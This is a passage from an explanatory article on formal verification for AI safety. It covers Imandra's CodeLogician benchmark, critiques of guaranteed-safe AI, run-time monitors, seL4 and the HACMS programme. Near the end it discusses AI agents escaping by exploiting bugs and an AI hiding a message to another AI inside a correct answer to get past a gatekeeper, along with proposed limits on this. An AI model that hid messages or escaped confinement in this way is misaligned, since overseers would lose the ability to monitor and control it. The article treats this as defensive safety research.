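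A result like this holds for the IML model of the program, and for the Python code only if the translation is faithful. It does not guarantee that the language model will translate the next program correctly or describe a correct result accurately.

People can also misdescribe results, and ImandraX's proofs about a calculation don't prevent mistakes in the text that explains it. In a case study of the exchange's fees, Lin and colleagues consider a rate of 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with a minimum charge of 11p. They correctly find that the minimum applies to trades below £2,444.44, but then write that on a £1,000 trade it amounts to 11 basis points, or 24 times the stated rate. The correct figures are 1.1 basis points and about 2.4 times.

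The difference matters most when a language model acts as an agent. A proof about code the agent wrote does not limit which emails the agent sends or what it deletes. To limit those actions, the system would have to pass them through a program that checks them, as in ARIA's original gatekeeper plan.

### How much does ImandraX add?

Lin and colleagues tried to measure this with 50 Python programs that model systems such as a nuclear reactor's safety controls, warehouse robots and the protocol that sets up secure web connections. They asked three questions about each program, such as how many distinct scenarios it allows, when a behaviour occurs, or whether a safety property can fail. Five language models answered using only the Python code: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Four other language models graded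 the answers from 0 to 1 on seven metrics.

| Metric | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| State space estimation | Giving the right number of distinct scenarios | 0.186 |
| Coverage completeness | Identifying most of the scenarios | 0.490 |
| Edge case detection | Finding rare or surprising cases | 0.597 |
| Outcome precision | Giving exact conditions, such as "below 620°C" instead of "not too hot" | 0.613 |
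| Direction accuracy | Reaching the right conclusion, for example on whether a property can fail | 0.635 |
| Decision boundary clarity | Identifying the exact conditions at which behaviour changes | 0.695 |
| Control flow understanding | Following the order and priority of the program's checks | 0.746 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.601, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.589. The gain Imandra reports is the gap between the models' overall scores and a perfect 1.0 for CodeLogician. CodeLogician got that 1.0 by definition rather than by measurement, because the reference answers came from ImandraX, so any program it had mistranslated would still have counted as correct.

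The lowest score is also partly due to the scoring formula, 1/(1 + log₂(difference + 1)), where the difference is between the language model's count and ImandraX's. A language model that answers 997 when ImandraX finds 1,000 regions scores one third, the same as one that answers 1 when ImandraX finds 4. The right count also depends on the definition of a scenario. For one environmental monitoring system, a language model counted broad categories of alert, while ImandraX counted every combination of conditions that its decomposition separated. A manager may want to know the broad categories, but a tester needs the combinations.

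Direction accuracy is a fairer measure, because whether a safety property can fail does not depend on how scenarios are counted. At an average score of 0.635, language models could still benefit a lot from a prover. Lin and colleagues describe two serious errors, one about a data protection system and one about a self-driving system. In both, a language model's answer was that a property could fail, although ImandraX had proved that it always holds. Such false alarms waste engineers' time, but overlooking a real danger would be worse, and the average score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

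All five language models now have more capable successors, and coding assistants can usually run programs, not just read them. A more informative benchmark would test current models that can run code, with and without ImandraX, and would take its reference answers from the behaviour of the original Python code. It could then catch CodeLogician's mistakes too. As a step in this direction, Lin and colleagues plan to supplement the language models' grades with tests generated from the regions.

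## Do the guarantees survive the objections about specification and scale?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can define harm exactly, that the world will behave as a model assumes, that a proof describes the code that runs, and that the method can work on large systems. They seldom dispute the proofs. The guarantees hold up well for narrow systems that engineers understand, like the car in the crosswind, but badly for systems that talk to people. AI has made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce since 2024, but this has not led to a proof that a large language model behaves well.

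### Can anyone write down what harm is?

For machines that make DNA to order, Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove that the risk of making something harmful stays below a set limit. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that this requires an exact definition of harm, and DNA can hurt people in several ways. It might encode a new virus, or somebody might insert it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Misinformation is even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

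One way around the problem is to specify something narrower than harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests marking the states that a particular system must not enter, without encoding everything people value. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the GS AI paper, applies the idea to DNA synthesis in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would let the machine make only those, since a small program can check whether a sequence is on the list.

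The board still has to judge what is harmful, and it may get this wrong. Researchers with a new and useful sequence would have to wait for approval. For some systems, nobody could draw up such a list. Ammann doesn't consider GS AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. That is a big concession, given how many people use chatbots.

Even a narrow specification can be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the items two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every item in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty list meets both conditions, so a program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet the specification. The specification should also have required the result to include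 every shared item.

An automated check found the gap by altering a correct answer and testing whether the specification rejected the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. GPT-4's specification still accepts the answer when the 3 is deleted, so it is too weak. Across the evaluation, checks of this kind found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. But somebody has to supply the correct answers, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

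Software can make this easier by asking users good questions. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is correct. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

ARIA is funding tools that would do something similar for larger systems. It expects that once AI finds most of the proofs, people will mainly check the specifications and assumptions, so it wants software that shows them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ImandraX could help with this. If a user asked it for any result that met GPT-4's specification, it might return the empty list, which would make the mistake obvious. Such tools show people the consequences of what they wrote, but they are less help with a harm that nobody put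 in the model, like the water that ran from the tank into the neighbour's cellar.

### When the wind is stronger than the model

The proof about the car assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 at each step. It shows that d, the position the car would reach next if the wind held steady, stays within 2 of the centre line. If d is 1.9, a change of 1 takes the car to 2.9, just inside the edge of the road at 3, but a real gust that changes the wind speed by 1.5 would take it to 3.4, off the road. The theorem is still true, because it covers only winds that change by at most 1, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the road in such a gust.

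The next step could be worse, because with the car at 3.4 the sensor might report anything up to 3.65, and Marabou checked the network only for readings up to 3.25. If the reading is higher than that, the network's next command could be anything.

Engineers can guard against this with a more cautious model. If the model allows the wind to change by 1.5, the proof has to keep d below 1.5 so that the car's next position stays below 3. Sensor errors can account for 0.75 of that, which leaves the network a tolerance of 0.75 instead of 1.25. The same induction then works for any network that meets this stricter property. But each further increase in the permitted wind change reduces the tolerance by the same amount, and at 2.25 there is none left, so no network could pass.

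Ammann defends cautious models in general, arguing that a model does not have to predict exactly what will happen as long as it includes everything that could. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. Ammann answers that a virus can't infect people if it can't enter their cells, so it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so it would miss a gene that lets bacteria make a poison.

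Ammann admits that a defence built on such checks is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the GS AI paper took shape, is much more pessimistic. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proposals about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The approach is more plausible for power grids and supply chains, which engineers already model well.

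Ammann also recommends run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming data with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. In one design, the software only has to verify that the backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, so engineers don't need to prove that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

A monitor in the car could estimate each change in the wind from three successive sensor readings and the network's last command. But sensor errors could make this estimate wrong by up to 1. The monitor could therefore be sure that the wind had exceeded the model's limit only if the estimate was above 2, and a gust of 1.5 could produce an estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. The monitor would also detect the gust only after it had moved the car. Monitoring works better when a system can go somewhat beyond its model's limits before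 serious harm occurs.

Hatfield-Dodds comments under Ammann's post that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't.

Much of the risk may also lie outside what the engineers modelled. Dickson notes that engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. By one analysis, programming failures account for only about 20% of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

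### Does the proof describe the code that runs?

When CodeLogician's language model translates a Python program into IML, any proof is about the translation, which can contain subtle mistakes. For instance, Imandra's real numbers are exact, whereas Python rounds and calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3. If a translation replaces Python's rounded numbers with exact ones, ImandraX can prove that the sum equals 0.3, even though the Python program gets a different result.

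Imandra's benchmark can't show how often translations go wrong, because it treats ImandraX's results as correct. Lahiri provides some evidence from a related task, in which language models read a description of some code and wrote conditions that its output should meet. On a large collection of real bugs in Java projects, these conditions caught one bug in eight. A correct condition can still miss a bug, so this is not an error rate, but it suggests that the conditions left out a lot of what the programmers intended. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor, so current models have probably improved further.

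Engineers can run the IML model alongside the original program and compare the results. The sample points from region decomposition are useful inputs for this, but they come from the IML model. Suppose a Python function treats the input 1,000 as a special case, and the language model omits this case from the translation. The IML model then has no separate region for 1,000, so the samples will probably not include it, and every comparison will pass.

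A more reliable solution is to prove things about the code that actually runs. The team behind the seL4 microkernel proved that the kernel's compiled code behaves the same way as the C code they had verified, so a faulty compiler could not undermine their result. Claude's 180 million lines of proofs are also about compiled code.

Another option is to verify the translator. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were all in parts that the proof assumed were correct: the front end, which reads the program, and the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers did not find in CompCert's verified core the kind of bug they had found in every other compiler. CodeLogician's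 language model is like an unverified front end, so engineers should expect bugs there too.

People who receive a proof also need to know that it applies to the system they are using. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA machine can't easily tell whether its circuits match those in the proof, and that a chatbot's users can't see which model is answering them over the internet. ARIA treats this as an open research problem. For a program on the user's own computer, a digital fingerprint of the file can show whether it is the program in the proof. Hardware is harder to check because it may need regular physical inspections.

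### How large a system can anyone verify?

The most ambitious proof by Daggitt and colleagues is about a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A neural network sets each dose based on the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current drug concentration. The proof models the body as a single volume of blood that absorbs and clears the drug at fixed rates.

The device waits until one dose has peaked before giving the next, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The network therefore mainly has to ensure that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would cause on its own does not exceed a safe limit. If the limit is 30 and the patient is at 22, the new dose may add at most 8. From this, Daggitt and colleagues prove that the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient receives. The theorem covers only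 overdoses, so it would also hold for a device that gave almost no antibiotic, even though the patient might die of the infection.

The proof takes about 1,200 lines in Rocq. Imandra was not suitable because the concentration follows exponential curves and the time of the peak involves a logarithm. Imandra's standard libraries lack both functions, as well as limits and derivatives. Daggitt and colleagues describe the missing library as mostly an engineering task, and they expect Imandra's users to build it over time.

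The dosing network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, which makes 9,089 adjustable numbers. A language model with 100 billion would be about eleven million times as large. Specifying safety is also harder for a language model. The dosing network takes five numbers within known ranges and returns one number, so a short inequality can express what makes it safe. Nobody has a similar inequality for whether a paragraph is honest, so even a much faster verifier would have no such property to check.

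Omohundro agrees that direct proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and prefers gatekeepers for this reason. The language model would have to supply a proof with each solution for the gatekeeper to check. The model's size then hardly matters, but somebody still has to find a proof about its output.

Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the seL4 kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years. The original proof had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. It did not cover another 1,800 lines of startup and assembly code. Changes also took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but the team needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

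DARPA's HACMS programme shows what this effort can achieve. Professional attackers had six weeks of access to several vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that the new version would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks with it and could not break in.

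In the next phase, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. They gave the attackers full control of an unverified section of the software, which included a camera application. While the quadcopter was flying, the attackers destroyed the camera application but could not affect the flight. The kernel had confined the unverified software, much as a wrapper is meant to confine a neural network.

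Fisher and colleagues excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The six weeks of failed attacks were a demanding test, but they don't prove security, and AI can now help attackers. The seL4 developers still run tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

### What AI has changed

AI has become much better at finding proofs. Ammann reported in 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, as developers trained language models on feedback from proof checkers.

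AI is also verifying real software. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries cover far more code than the seL4 team could have verified by hand. 3DGen uses AI agents to turn the written standards for network data formats into formal specifications, and conventional software then generates programs that provably follow those specifications. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has done this for 20 formats. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. 3DGen is a partial counterexample, though it starts from documents that engineers wrote to be precise.

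The problems in miniF2F come with exact formal statements, so a language model only has to find the proofs. Some properties of software are also easy to state exactly, such as never reading memory that belongs to another program. AI can now produce many more proofs of this kind, including proofs about code that AI wrote. It could also help verify a gatekeeper or the software that confines an AI agent to a test environment.

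Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. That seems right, although the two overlap. Verified software would make an agent less likely to escape by exploiting a bug and a thief less likely to steal a powerful model, which are both safety problems. It would not stop an agent from misusing access its owner had given it.

A gatekeeper also has to guard against an AI system that hides a message in a correct answer. If thousands of programs meet a specification, the system could choose one that carries a message to another AI. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. This would often be too strict, because most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice could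 carry. Neither rule would help with an agent's emails, because the gatekeeper would first need a formal definition of an acceptable email.
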